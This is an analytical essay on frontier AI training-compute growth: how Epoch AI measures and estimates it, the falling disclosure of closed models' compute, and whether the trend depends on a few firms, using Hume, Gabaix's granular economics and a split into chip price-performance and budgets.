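# Frontier AI training compute: a trend made by many actors or by a few firms

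## What frontier training compute is and how its growth is measured

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. The computers repeatedly run examples through the model, measure the error in its outputs, and adjust the parameters to reduce that error. The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is a measure of chip speed. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the main public database on training compute, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and GPT-4, from 2023, about 2 × 10²⁵. Epoch attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024 to larger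 scale, which is the main reason to track training compute.

A training run is one complete execution of that process, and a model's compute figure covers only the run that produced the released version, not the experiments before it. Those experiments can use more compute than the run itself. They took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). So a model's figure can fall while the compute used for the whole project rises. OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to the estimate in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), but probably used more when experiments are included. What counts as part of a run is also somewhat arbitrary. For example, a developer can have a large model write training data for a smaller one, and there is no settled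 rule on whether the small model's total should then include the large model's.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released. Epoch's current dashboard follows the top five language models. When Epoch varied the cut-off from one model to twenty in 2024, the growth rate stayed fairly stable, so the choice seems to matter little. "Frontier" here refers to training compute, and the model trained with the most compute is often not the best one. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have multiplied the compute of the largest runs by more than fifty. Epoch also keeps a broader category, notable models, for systems that set a benchmark record, drew many citations or users, or mattered historically.

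Several kinds of organisation contribute to a large training run. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind design the models and decide how large a run to attempt. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to parent companies that own vast numbers of chips. The largest data-centre owners, known as "hyperscalers", are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. They held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world total, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Lenders and investors help finance the chips and buildings. They matter most to "neoclouds", newer companies such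 as CoreWeave that borrow to buy chips and rent them out.

### Fivefold a year

If compute multiplies by a factor *g* every year, it doubles every ln 2 / ln *g* years. For *g* = 5, that is 0.693 / 1.609 ≈ 0.43 years, or about 5.2 months. At that rate, compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, so a 10,000-fold rise takes a little under six years. The top-five trend on Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, as updated on November 5, 2026, has risen roughly 10,000-fold since 2020.

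Small differences in *g* compound quickly. At 4x a year, compute doubles every six months and grows about a thousandfold in five years, while at 6x it grows nearly 7,800-fold over the same period. The intervals in the table below therefore matter as much as the central figures. The first four rows come from Epoch AI's May 2024 study, and the last comes from its current figures, with the interval taken from Epoch's summary of its findings.

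| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x–4.6x | 5.9 months |
| Running top ten, all fields | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x–5.7x | 5.0 months |
| Running top ten, after the slowdown | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x–4.9x | 5.8 months |
| Top ten language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x–7.3x | 5.2 months |
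| Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5x | 4x–6x | 5.2 months |

The second and third rows describe the same models. The frontier grew 5.3x a year over the whole period from 2010, but a single rate fits the data badly. Epoch resampled the data a thousand times, and a curve with a change in growth rate fit better than a simple exponential every time. The date of the change is much less certain, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. The growth rate after the change also depends on modelling choices. The 4.2x figure excludes two game-playing outliers, and a curve that allows a sudden jump in compute as well as a change in growth rate gives 4.8x.

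Epoch's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that researchers in the early 2010s ran experiments that were small for the available hardware, so they could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, and assembling these takes time and money. If this explanation is right, the slowdown marks the point at which growth began to depend on decisions to build expensive clusters.

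The training compute of notable language models started from a low base and grew about 9.5x a year after the transformer, the design behind nearly all of them, was invented in June 2017. Around mid-2020, close to the release of GPT-3, the largest language models caught up with the overall frontier, and their compute growth slowed to about 5x a year.

The growth rates in the table, 4.2x a year in the 2024 study and 5x in 2026, are not evidence of an acceleration. The first rate covers the top ten models of any kind since 2018 and the second covers the top language models since 2020, and their intervals overlap between 4x and 4.9x. In 2024, Epoch recommended summarising overall growth as 4x to 5x a year.

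Epoch also checked that summary against known models. If the largest training run grew 4x a year from GPT-3 in May 2020, it would reach 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4 × 10²⁵ by December 2023, when Google unveiled Gemini Ultra. Growth of 5x a year would give 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Gemini Ultra 5 × 10²⁵, both between the two projections. This test is weaker than it looks because the 4–5x rate came partly from those same models. Using only data from before GPT-3, the rate could have been 3.2x (fitted to notable models) or 6.9x (fitted to the frontier), and the resulting forecasts for GPT-4 would have differed by a factor of almost nine.

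### Estimating a run that nobody disclosed

Some developers publish a compute figure, which Epoch AI enters in its database. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page describes the three methods it uses to estimate compute when developers don't publish a figure.

Epoch prefers to count the operations. For a language model the rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) that pass through the model in training, repeats included. Each token costs about two operations per parameter on the way forward, a multiplication and an addition, and about twice as many on the way back, when the computer works out how to change the parameters. That makes six. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its run took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Some models send each token through only part of the network, and for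 those N counts only the active part.

If the size of the model or its data is secret, it may still be possible to calculate compute from the hardware. Compute equals the number of chips, times the seconds they ran, times each chip's peak speed, times utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they actually reached. GPT-4 is the best-known case. OpenAI never published the details, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data put the run at around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations a second in the usual 16-bit format, and large runs typically reach 30–50% of peak. These figures give a total between 1.8 and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch's estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵.

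As a last resort, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute it knows, then finds the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. The estimate is the median across benchmarks. When Epoch tested this on models with known compute, leaving each out of the fit in turn, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of 4.6 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-v2. Epoch does not use the method for reasoning models, which now include nearly every leading model, because they use extra compute while answering and so score higher than their training alone would explain.

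Where better evidence is missing, training compute has to be inferred from hints. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025)). Epoch derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP from cost remarks like this. It gave no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 but judged that they probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

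Epoch grades its estimates by how uncertain they are. A "confident" figure should be right within a factor of 3 either way, a "likely" one within 10 and a "speculative" one within about 30. On a curve that rises fivefold a year, those factors equal about 8 months, 17 months and just over two years of growth. GPT-4's figure, which relies on leaked chip counts, is speculative. Errors of this size have a limited effect on a 10,000-fold trend across many models, as long as they don't all lean the same way, but they can make any claim about a single year unreliable.

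### The missing figures for 2026

Developers have been disclosing less while their training runs have become more important. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of their most resource-intensive models. The first two estimation methods need these figures. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI companies reveal, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Stanford HAI named compute among the major gaps.

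Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, looked for training-compute figures for 62 AI systems, with a cut-off of August 12, 2026, in Epoch's data, a series derived from it, and release reports. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had a figure. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 did not, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Costa chose the systems for a particular analysis and warns that they are not a census, so 19 out of 27 is not an estimate of the industry-wide share. The difference between open and closed systems is harder to attribute to selection, because open-weight models reveal their parameter count, N, and companies have the most reason to withhold information about their closed models.

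Other researchers have had the same problem. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) identifies only one source for the parameter and token counts of large proprietary models, a set of estimates on the website lifearchitect.ai. It uses these estimates and repeats the analysis without them as a check. Agreement between publications adds little reassurance, because Costa and Stanford HAI both draw their compute figures largely from Epoch.

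As a result, the top of the curve has not moved for over a year. As of September 2026, the largest run with an Epoch estimate was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have passed 3 × 10²⁷ by then. The public data don't show whether the record stopped growing for a while or someone broke it in private.

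Where developers don't disclose training compute, outsiders have tried to estimate it from what they know about power supplies and chips. One calculation, in the discussion of *My picture of the present in AI* on the forum LessWrong, assumes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos trained on 300 megawatts' worth of chips for three months at 40% utilisation, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* uses the same figure for the largest models of 2026. The figure is close to Epoch's long-run trend, as *Over eight months of progress in two* points out about a similar guess of 10²⁷. But it is poor confirmation of the trend, because the 300 megawatts is an assumption about how Anthropic divided a fleet of one or two gigawatts. Assuming 100 megawatts gives about 4 × 10²⁶, less than Grok 4, and assuming 600 gives about 2.6 × 10²⁷. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer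 in 2025 that he expected no new run of 10²⁷ before 2027, but without disclosure it is hard to say whether he was wrong.

"Fivefold a year since 2020" is a well-supported description of growth up to about the middle of 2025, but it is closer to an extrapolation after that. The interval of 4x to 6x doesn't account for this problem, since the fit leaves out models that have no compute estimate. Even a year without growth could be hard to detect, because the largest run would then be five times smaller than the trend implies, and Epoch allows a larger error than that on a "likely" estimate. Spending offers some indirect evidence that growth continued. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on compute rose about 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, but that money also pays for experiments and for serving customers.

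The well-measured part of the curve is long enough to ask what kept growth so steady, and whether the curve would look much the same if any one organisation had chosen otherwise. For example, OpenAI might never have trained GPT-4, Microsoft might have declined to build the data centres, or a lender might have turned a neocloud away. "Much the same" can be taken to mean that growth stays within Epoch's interval of 4x to 6x a year. That range is wide, since six years at 4x instead of 5x would leave the largest training run almost four times smaller.

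## When many independent contributors make a trend steady

In *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* (1742), the Scottish philosopher David Hume proposed that events that depend on a few people owe a great deal to chance, or to "secret and unknown causes", while those that arise from a great number of people often have causes an observer can identify. He thought the slow rise of the English commons, as trade and industry grew, was easier to explain than the decline of Spain and the rise of France, which he attributed to who happened to lead each country. Had Henry IV, Cardinal Richelieu and Louis XIV been Spaniards, he wrote, and Philip II and his successors Frenchmen, the histories of the two nations would have been reversed.

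Hume's first reason is that a slight bias in a die may not show in a few throws but will in a great many. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, the probability that heads outnumber tails is about 54% in 100 throws and about 98% in 10,000. This works only if the throws are independent and the bias stays fixed. If the bias changed every morning, 10,000 throws would give a precise estimate of today's bias but no information about tomorrow's. Hume then compares the bias to a passion that spreads through a people like a "contagion", which is a different mechanism.

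Hume's second reason is that the causes that move a multitude are "of a grosser and more stubborn nature" than those that move a few people, whose course can change with a small accident of health, education or fortune. This claim about human affairs holds only some of the time. Hume's example is avarice, which he thought acted on everyone everywhere, making the growth of commerce easier to explain than the growth of learning. But the desire for gain acts on a board of directors about as reliably as on a crowd of shopkeepers, so a few profit-seeking firms may be more predictable than his rule implies. A multitude can also act for a flimsy reason, as when a rumour starts a bank run.

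### The arithmetic of averaging

A standard formula shows how much the number of contributors matters and how much their independence does. Take a total to which N actors contribute, such as the yearly spending of N firms. Actor *i* has a share *wᵢ* of the total and grows at a rate *gᵢ*, so the total grows at the weighted average of the individual rates, Σ*wᵢgᵢ*. Suppose that every actor's growth rate has the same standard deviation *s*, the usual measure of volatility, and that every pair of growth rates has the same correlation *r*. The variance of the total's growth, which is its standard deviation squared, then has one term for each actor and one for each pair:

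Variance = s² Σ wᵢ² + r s² Σ wᵢwⱼ (the last sum taken over all pairs with i ≠ j)

The sum of the squared shares, Σ*wᵢ²*, is the Herfindahl index, H. Because the shares add up to 1, the products of all pairs of shares, including each share with itself, also add up to 1. The pairs with *i* ≠ *j* must therefore add up to 1 − H, and the formula becomes

Variance = s²[H + r(1 − H)] = s²[r + (1 − r)H]

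H runs from 1/N, when all actors are the same size, to 1, when a single actor has everything. Its inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of actors. Five equal firms have an H of 0.2 and an effective number of 5. If one of the five has 60% of the total and the others 10% each, H is 0.4 and the effective number falls to 2.5.

The formula also separates two kinds of shock. A firm-specific shock, such as a strike or a failed product, hits one actor and contributes the term (1 − r)H. A common shock, such as a rise in interest rates, hits many actors at once and contributes the term r. Because r is not multiplied by H, adding actors does not reduce it, and the volatility of the total can never fall below *s*√r.

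The table gives the volatility of the total as a multiple of *s*, the volatility of a single actor.

| Correlation r | 1,000 equal actors | 5 equal actors | 1,000 actors, one with half the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

When contributors are independent, a total with five of them is about 14 times as volatile as a total with a thousand. When their correlation is 0.5, the five-contributor total is only 9% more volatile. Correlation can therefore matter more than the number of contributors. With a correlation of 0.2, the total from a thousand equal contributors is as volatile as the total from five independent ones. Even with only five equal contributors, common shocks account for five-sixths of the variance when the correlation is 0.5.

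The last column shows the effect of uneven shares. If one of a thousand independent actors accounts for half the total, the effective number of actors is about four, and the total is more volatile than that of five equal independent actors.

The formula applies to sums, such as total spending on chips. The largest training run so far is a maximum, not a sum, so the formula is relevant to frontier compute mainly through the budgets and hardware behind the runs.

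### Why a million firms may not be enough

*The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) begins with the calculation behind economists' long-held belief that firm-specific shocks cancel out in a national economy. If an economy had a million independent firms of equal size, each with a volatility of 12% a year, its output would have a volatility of 12% divided by the square root of a million, or 0.012%. Measured volatility is around 1%, so shocks to the whole economy seemed necessary to explain the rest.

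The 1/√N rule assumes that the N firms are equal in size, but firm sizes in the United States roughly follow Zipf's law. Under this law, the number of firms above a given size halves whenever that size doubles, so most firms are tiny and a few are enormous. As such an economy gains firms, its largest firms also tend to get larger, so the share of the largest firm shrinks very slowly, in proportion to 1/ln N. Gabaix proves that the volatility of output then falls at the same slow rate. Going from a thousand firms to a million would cut volatility about 32-fold if the firms were equal, but only by half under Zipf's law. In simulations with a million firms, Gabaix gets an output volatility of about 1.4%, more than a hundred times the figure for equal firms.

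The result also assumes that a large firm is about as volatile, in percentage terms, as a smaller one. In Gabaix's example, if Walmart doubles its number of supermarkets, the new ones share its management, logistics and mistakes, so they diversify the company much less than the same number of independent shops would.

To test the idea, Gabaix used the 100 largest American firms in each year from 1952 to 2008, excluding oil, energy and finance. He subtracted the group's average growth in sales per worker from each firm's growth, weighted the difference by the firm's sales relative to GDP, and added up the results. This sum, the "granular residual", statistically explained between a quarter and a half of the variation in GDP growth per person, depending on the version. Gabaix's summary figure is about a third.

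A ten-week strike at General Motors in 1970 shows the size of the effect. The company's sales, which had equalled about 2.5% of GDP the year before, fell by 31%. After subtracting the change in the rest of the industry, Gabaix estimates that the strike directly reduced GDP by about half a percent, in a year when the economy grew three percentage points less than usual. The direct effect would then account for a sixth of the shortfall. The total would be about half if knock-on effects tripled the damage, as his regressions suggest.

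### Telling firm-specific shocks from common ones

The estimate of a third depends on separating shocks to large firms from common shocks that also affect them. Gabaix gives the example of an economy where one firm makes half of all output and a million tiny firms make the rest. In some year the big firm grows 6%, the small ones average zero, and the economy grows 3%. If a common shock had raised every firm's growth by 3%, the small firms' own setbacks must have lowered theirs by 3% on average. That is next to impossible for a million independent firms, so the growth almost certainly came from a shock to the big firm.

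That inference fails if the big firm responds more strongly than the others to the same event, as some evidence suggests big firms do. Carlucio (2023), in *From Macro to Micro*, found that larger exporters reacted more to common shocks. These stronger reactions made up 30% of the variance of the exporters' granular residual, but 60% of what the residual contributed to the variance of total growth. On those figures, more than half of an apparently firm-specific effect came from common shocks that large firms magnified. Di Giovanni, Levchenko and Mejean (2018), in *Foreign Shocks as Granular Fluctuations*, found that the largest firms were the main channel through which foreign shocks reached France between 1993 and 2007.

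Yeh (2021), in *Can an Individual Large Firm Impact the U.S. Business Cycle?*, questions the assumption about volatility. Using confidential census data on all American employers, he found that volatility falls steeply as firms grow. When he repeated the simulations with less volatile large firms, firm-specific shocks explained at most 15% of fluctuations in the American economy, compared with about 35% in earlier work. Earlier estimates used data for listed companies that included their foreign sales, so Yeh's lower figure is probably more accurate for the American economy.

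Gabaix's own data give a further reason for caution, because even small correlations between firms add up across a hundred of them. The average correlation between the growth rates of two of his top 100 firms was between 0.02 and 0.07, depending on the measure. He concludes that most firm-level variation is idiosyncratic, which is right for a single firm. But by the formula above, 100 equal firms would have a volatility of 0.10*s* if independent, 0.18*s* at his lowest correlation and 0.29*s* at his highest. With those correlations, common shocks would supply roughly 70% to 90% of the variance. Real firms are less equal, which would raise the firm-specific share.

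However, correlation doesn't prove that the original shock was shared. Firms buy from one another, so trouble at one spreads to its suppliers and customers. Gabaix describes a model in which every shock starts in a single firm, yet over 90% of the variance of output appears to come from firms moving together. The *r* in the formula therefore measures how closely actors move together, and explaining why they do requires other evidence.

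### Small countries and the largest firm

If concentration makes totals volatile, countries with more concentrated economies should have more volatile growth. *Country Size, International Trade, and Aggregate Fluctuations in Granular Economies* (di Giovanni and Levchenko, 2012) compared 143 countries from 1970 to 2006, adjusting for income per person. A country 10% larger had growth about 1.4% less volatile, and a country with half a percent of world GDP, such as Poland or South Africa, was about twice as volatile as the United States. Sales in smaller countries were also more concentrated in a few firms, as measured by the Herfindahl index. New Zealand is an extreme case, since the sales of one dairy company, Fonterra, equal 7% of its GDP, and the next-largest dairy producer is 1.3% of Fonterra's size.

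Di Giovanni and Levchenko report that a model fitted to firm sizes closely reproduces the link between size and volatility. The raw concentration figures are less decisive. In countries with good data, a country that is 10% larger tends to have an H that is 1.1% to 2.8% lower, depending on the sample. Because volatility varies with the square root of H, this would lower volatility by about 0.6% to 1.4%, or between two-fifths and all of the observed difference. The comparison fits the theory well, but it doesn't rule out other differences between small and large countries as explanations, such as small countries specialising in fewer industries.

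Arata (2020), in *The Role of Granularity in the Variance and Tail Probability*, proves that under Zipf's law the largest firm accounts on average for at least half of the variance that firm-specific shocks cause, even when the number of firms grows without limit. A simplified case shows why. If the second firm is half the size of the first, the third is a third the size of the first, and so on, the squares of their sizes are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. The first firm supplies 61% of that sum. When sizes are more even, the largest firm's share shrinks towards zero as more firms join.

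Arata then studied more than a million Japanese firms. The largest company, Toyota, accounted for 17.3% of the firm-driven variance. Firm-specific shocks alone would give quarterly growth a standard deviation of about 0.3%. The actual figure is 1.4%, or 0.8% on a measure less sensitive to extreme quarters. These shocks therefore explain some of the ordinary ups and downs, but not the large falls. Arata estimates that Japanese GDP falls by more than 2% in about one quarter in thirty, while firm-specific shocks alone would produce such a fall less than once in ten thousand quarters.

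The finding about large falls depends on even Toyota being small relative to Japan's economy. Toyota's sales equal about 2% of Japan's GDP, whereas the five hyperscalers each hold an average of 14% of the world's AI computing power. With shares that large, a bad year for one company could noticeably lower the total.

### Number, evenness and independence

A trend averages out its contributors' individual choices if there are many contributors, none is much larger than the rest, and their choices are independent. The Herfindahl index measures the first two conditions together, and the correlation between contributors' choices measures the third. A trend can meet any two of these conditions without meeting the other.

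Suppose a thousand investors contribute equal shares of a fund's monthly inflows, and each decides how much to invest by reading the same newsletter. Their shares are equal, so H is 0.001, and a count of investors would class the inflows as a many-actor trend. But if the correlation between any two investors is 0.9, the inflows are 95% as volatile as a single investor's contributions, because the newsletter's writer in effect decides for all of them.

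Partial copying is enough to remove most of the steadiness that comes from averaging. If 500 of the investors follow the newsletter exactly and the other 500 make up their own minds, the total has a volatility of 0.50*s*, the same as in the table's case of a thousand independent actors, one of which owns half. The copiers behave as one large investor, whose swings the independent half can't average out.

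The formula has no term for who controls the signal, which matters a great deal. If farmers respond to the price of wheat as the investors did to the newsletter, their planting decisions may be just as closely correlated, and the total harvest just as volatile, but no single person can change the price on a whim. Hume's "stubborn" causes are of this kind. The members of a trend that follows such a cause all move when it moves, so they are far from independent, but the trend may still be fairly predictable as long as the cause moves slowly.

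A count of the actors behind a trend has to count separate decisions. Ten firms may count as one actor if they all need the same lender's approval. A conglomerate whose divisions set their own budgets may count as several. For training compute, developers, chip owners and lenders all make decisions, and the number of separate decisions could differ for each group.

### Smoothness and the loss of a member

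A steady trend can depend entirely on one organisation. If a state electricity monopoly adds 5% to its capacity every year under a fixed plan, the trend is almost perfectly smooth. H equals 1, the worst possible value, but *s* is close to zero, so the variance is too. The trend would still end if the government cancelled the plan.

The thousand newsletter readers are the reverse case. Their total varies a lot from month to month, but if any one of them left, the fund would lose only a thousandth of its inflows. Volatility and dependence on a member therefore need separate measures. Volatility depends on *s*, *r* and H together. If a member leaves and nobody else reacts, the immediate loss is that member's share.

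Losing even a large member delays a fast-growing total only briefly. If a total grows fivefold a year and a member with a share *w* disappears, the remaining members make up the loss in ln(1/(1 − w))/ln 5 years, provided they keep growing at the old rate. That is about five hours for one of a thousand equal members, about seven weeks for one of five, and a little over five months for a member with half the total.

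This result depends mostly on the others growing as before. They may instead take over the lost member's customers, staff and suppliers, which would shorten the delay. Hume allowed for this in his own rule. He argued that poets and scientists are always few, but that the taste and education of their people form them. Nobody can explain why Homer lived when and where he did, though there may be good reasons why one nation was more learned than its neighbours. If the conditions that produce such a poet are common enough, losing one matters less than his fame suggests.

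When one firm leaves, the others may also cut back, because its exit can frighten their lenders or remove their reason to compete. The total then falls by much more than the departing firm's share. The effect also depends on whether the firm comes back. General Motors' sales rose by 36% in the year after the 1970 strike, so that shock reversed quickly, whereas a permanent closure would have tested whether Ford and Chrysler could fill the gap.

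The steady rise in training compute could come from many independent contributors, from a few firms responding to the same slow-moving cause, or from one or two firms that have kept to their plans. The smoothness of the past trend gives little help in choosing between these explanations, because a growth curve reflects only the shocks its contributors happened to suffer. If no large contributor left during the period, the curve contains almost no information about what would happen if one did.

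## Cheaper chips and larger budgets as separate sources of growth

A developer can train a larger model by spending more money or by getting more computation for each dollar. Different people control the two. Chip designers and manufacturers have the most influence on price-performance, the computing power that a dollar buys, while developers and their backers set the budget. Training compute is the product:

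training compute = operations per dollar × dollars spent

On Epoch AI's dashboard, training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020, training costs 3.5x a year, and chip performance per dollar 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying the growth in costs by the improvement in chips gives 5.2x, slightly more than the 5x growth in compute. The two need not match exactly, because the chip series starts three years after the compute series. Inflation may also explain some of the gap, since the chip figure is in constant dollars. Before adjustment for inflation, the chip figure is 1.45x a year, which would make the product 5.1x.

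Better chips alone would add 49% to training compute in a year and larger budgets alone 250%, but together they add about 420% because their effects multiply. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so the growth can be divided between the two sources. Of the total 0.717 orders of magnitude a year, chips contribute 0.173 (24%) and budgets 0.544 (76%). Epoch AI's 90% interval for chip improvement is 36% to 66% a year, which would put the chips' share between 20% and 29%. Epoch AI has also used a lower estimate of 35% a year, which would put the share just under 20%.

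Better chips supplied about a quarter of the growth on average, but their contribution varied widely over the period. Price-performance rose only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips. If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, better chips supplied about 4% of the growth before mid-2024 and 43% afterwards. In Epoch AI's data, Blackwell's share of spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to 79% in the last quarter of 2025. Much of the improvement in price-performance therefore came from one company's product launch.

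### What a training run costs

Developers rarely publish what a run cost, so researchers have to estimate that too. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) studied 41 top-ten frontier models from October 2015 to December 2023. They worked out the price of the chips, servers and networking behind each run, then calculated the run's cost as electricity plus the value the hardware lost during training. On their assumptions, hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year as better chips come out, so a three-month run uses up about 8% of its starting value.

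On this measure, the cost of frontier runs grew 2.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. Cottier and colleagues also estimated costs from cloud rental prices, which gave costs about twice as high but a similar growth rate of 2.5x a year. The estimated growth rate is therefore more reliable than the estimated cost of any one model.

The 2.4x figure is well below the 3.5x on Epoch's current dashboard. It covers an earlier period, but part of the difference may come from TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs for itself. Google had never sold them, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their cost. Excluding the models trained on TPUs raises cost growth to about 3x a year, which also fits the compute data better. Cottier and colleagues assume that price-performance improves 1.38x a year. Combined with cost growth of 2.4x, that implies compute growth of 3.3x, well short of the 4.2x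 that Epoch measured for the top ten models since 2018. Cost growth of 3x implies compute growth of 4.1x. However, the 1.38x rate leaves out gains from shorter number formats, which could also close some of the gap.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) calculates investment growth by dividing compute growth of 5x a year by hardware improvement of 1.4x a year, which gives 3.57x. The two parts match the total by construction, so this split can't confirm other splits, and any other source of compute growth is counted as investment. For example, Epoch AI found in a small sample of 22 models that utilisation rose about 1.1x a year. Allowing for that would lower 3.57x to about 3.2x.

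| Estimate | Period | Price-performance, per year | Budgets, per year | Product | Share from chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI dashboard | since 2020 (chips since 2023) | 1.49x | 3.5x | 5.2x | 24% |
| Cottier and colleagues | 2015–2023 | 1.38x | 2.4x | 3.3x | 27% |
| Cottier and colleagues, without TPUs | 2015–2023 | 1.38x | 3.0x | 4.1x | 23% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2010–2022 | 1.4x | 3.57x | 5.0x | 21% |

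The shares in the last column agree closely, but the estimates are not independent because they all use Epoch's research for the chip trend. Only a large error in that trend would overturn the main result. For chips to supply half of fivefold annual growth, price-performance would have to improve about 2.2x every year.

A training run costs much less than the hardware it uses, which someone has to buy beforehand. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final run cost $40 million and that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. The buyer has to expect other uses for the hardware after the run ends. Purchase costs grew 2.5x a year, about as fast as run costs. Developers also pay for experiments and staff. Staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail. The hardware cost of developing a model, including experiments,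 rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4.

More recent figures cover whole companies. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, including the cost of serving customers.

None of these splits shows what would have happened to budgets if chips had stopped improving. Cheaper computation can make a larger run worth paying for, so some of the growth in budgets may be an indirect effect of better chips. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) models how much a profit-maximising developer should spend as technology improves. It assumes that hardware improves 1.37x a year and algorithms 3x. Under most of its assumptions about demand, fivefold growth in training compute is faster than profit would justify. The exception is a market where returns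 to model quality diminish only slightly. If this analysis is right, technical progress alone doesn't explain the budgets. Developers must either expect customers to keep paying for better models or have aims other than profit, and a few executives and investors could change those expectations or aims.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI estimates that, for frontier models since 2018, the number of chips in a training run grew 1.69x a year, the length of the run 1.53x, and the speed of each chip 1.41x. On a log scale, more chips accounted for about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer runs 33% and faster chips 27%. The three rates multiply to only 3.6x, against a directly measured 4.2x, because each estimate is missing data for different models. Among the top five models, additional chips accounted for 48% of the growth.

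Faster chips account for 27% of growth in the physical split, and better price-performance accounts for 24% in the financial split. The similarity is a coincidence, since price-performance depends on a chip's price and speed per chip does not. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and is roughly 200 times as powerful, so it provides about 37 times the performance per dollar. The full 200-fold gain counts as chip improvement in the physical split, while in the financial split only the 37-fold gain does, and the 5.5-fold rise in price counts as higher spending by the buyer.

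The financial split is more useful than the physical one for counting decision-makers, because extra chips and more expensive chips both have to come out of someone's budget. The physical split is useful to an engineer working out what a data centre has to contain.

Developers can also increase training compute without buying hardware, by training for longer on the chips they already have. A developer that trains one model on its cluster for six months instead of three doubles the compute, but it can't use the cluster for anything else during the extra three months. About a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer runs, though runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely.

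### The comparison with Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by a factor of about 1.41 a year. This is far slower than the growth of training compute but close to the improvement in price-performance. Moore's law is also the best-known case of a technological trend that stayed steady for decades.

Moore's law resembles Hume's multitude in that its gains came from many separate improvements in optics, chemistry, materials and circuit design, made by engineers at many companies and universities. When one approach stopped producing gains, another could often replace it.

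The timing of new chip generations was less spontaneous, because from the 1990s the American semiconductor industry, later joined by its counterparts in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, published a shared roadmap of what each generation would need and when. An equipment maker could design a machine for a factory that didn't exist yet, confident that other suppliers were working towards the same date. The roadmap made firms' decisions more correlated, but it probably also made the trend steadier by tying them to a schedule that changed slowly.

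*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling chip density now requires more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, according to *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, a summary of the same work from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Research effort therefore had to grow by about 7% a year to keep chip density doubling at the same pace.

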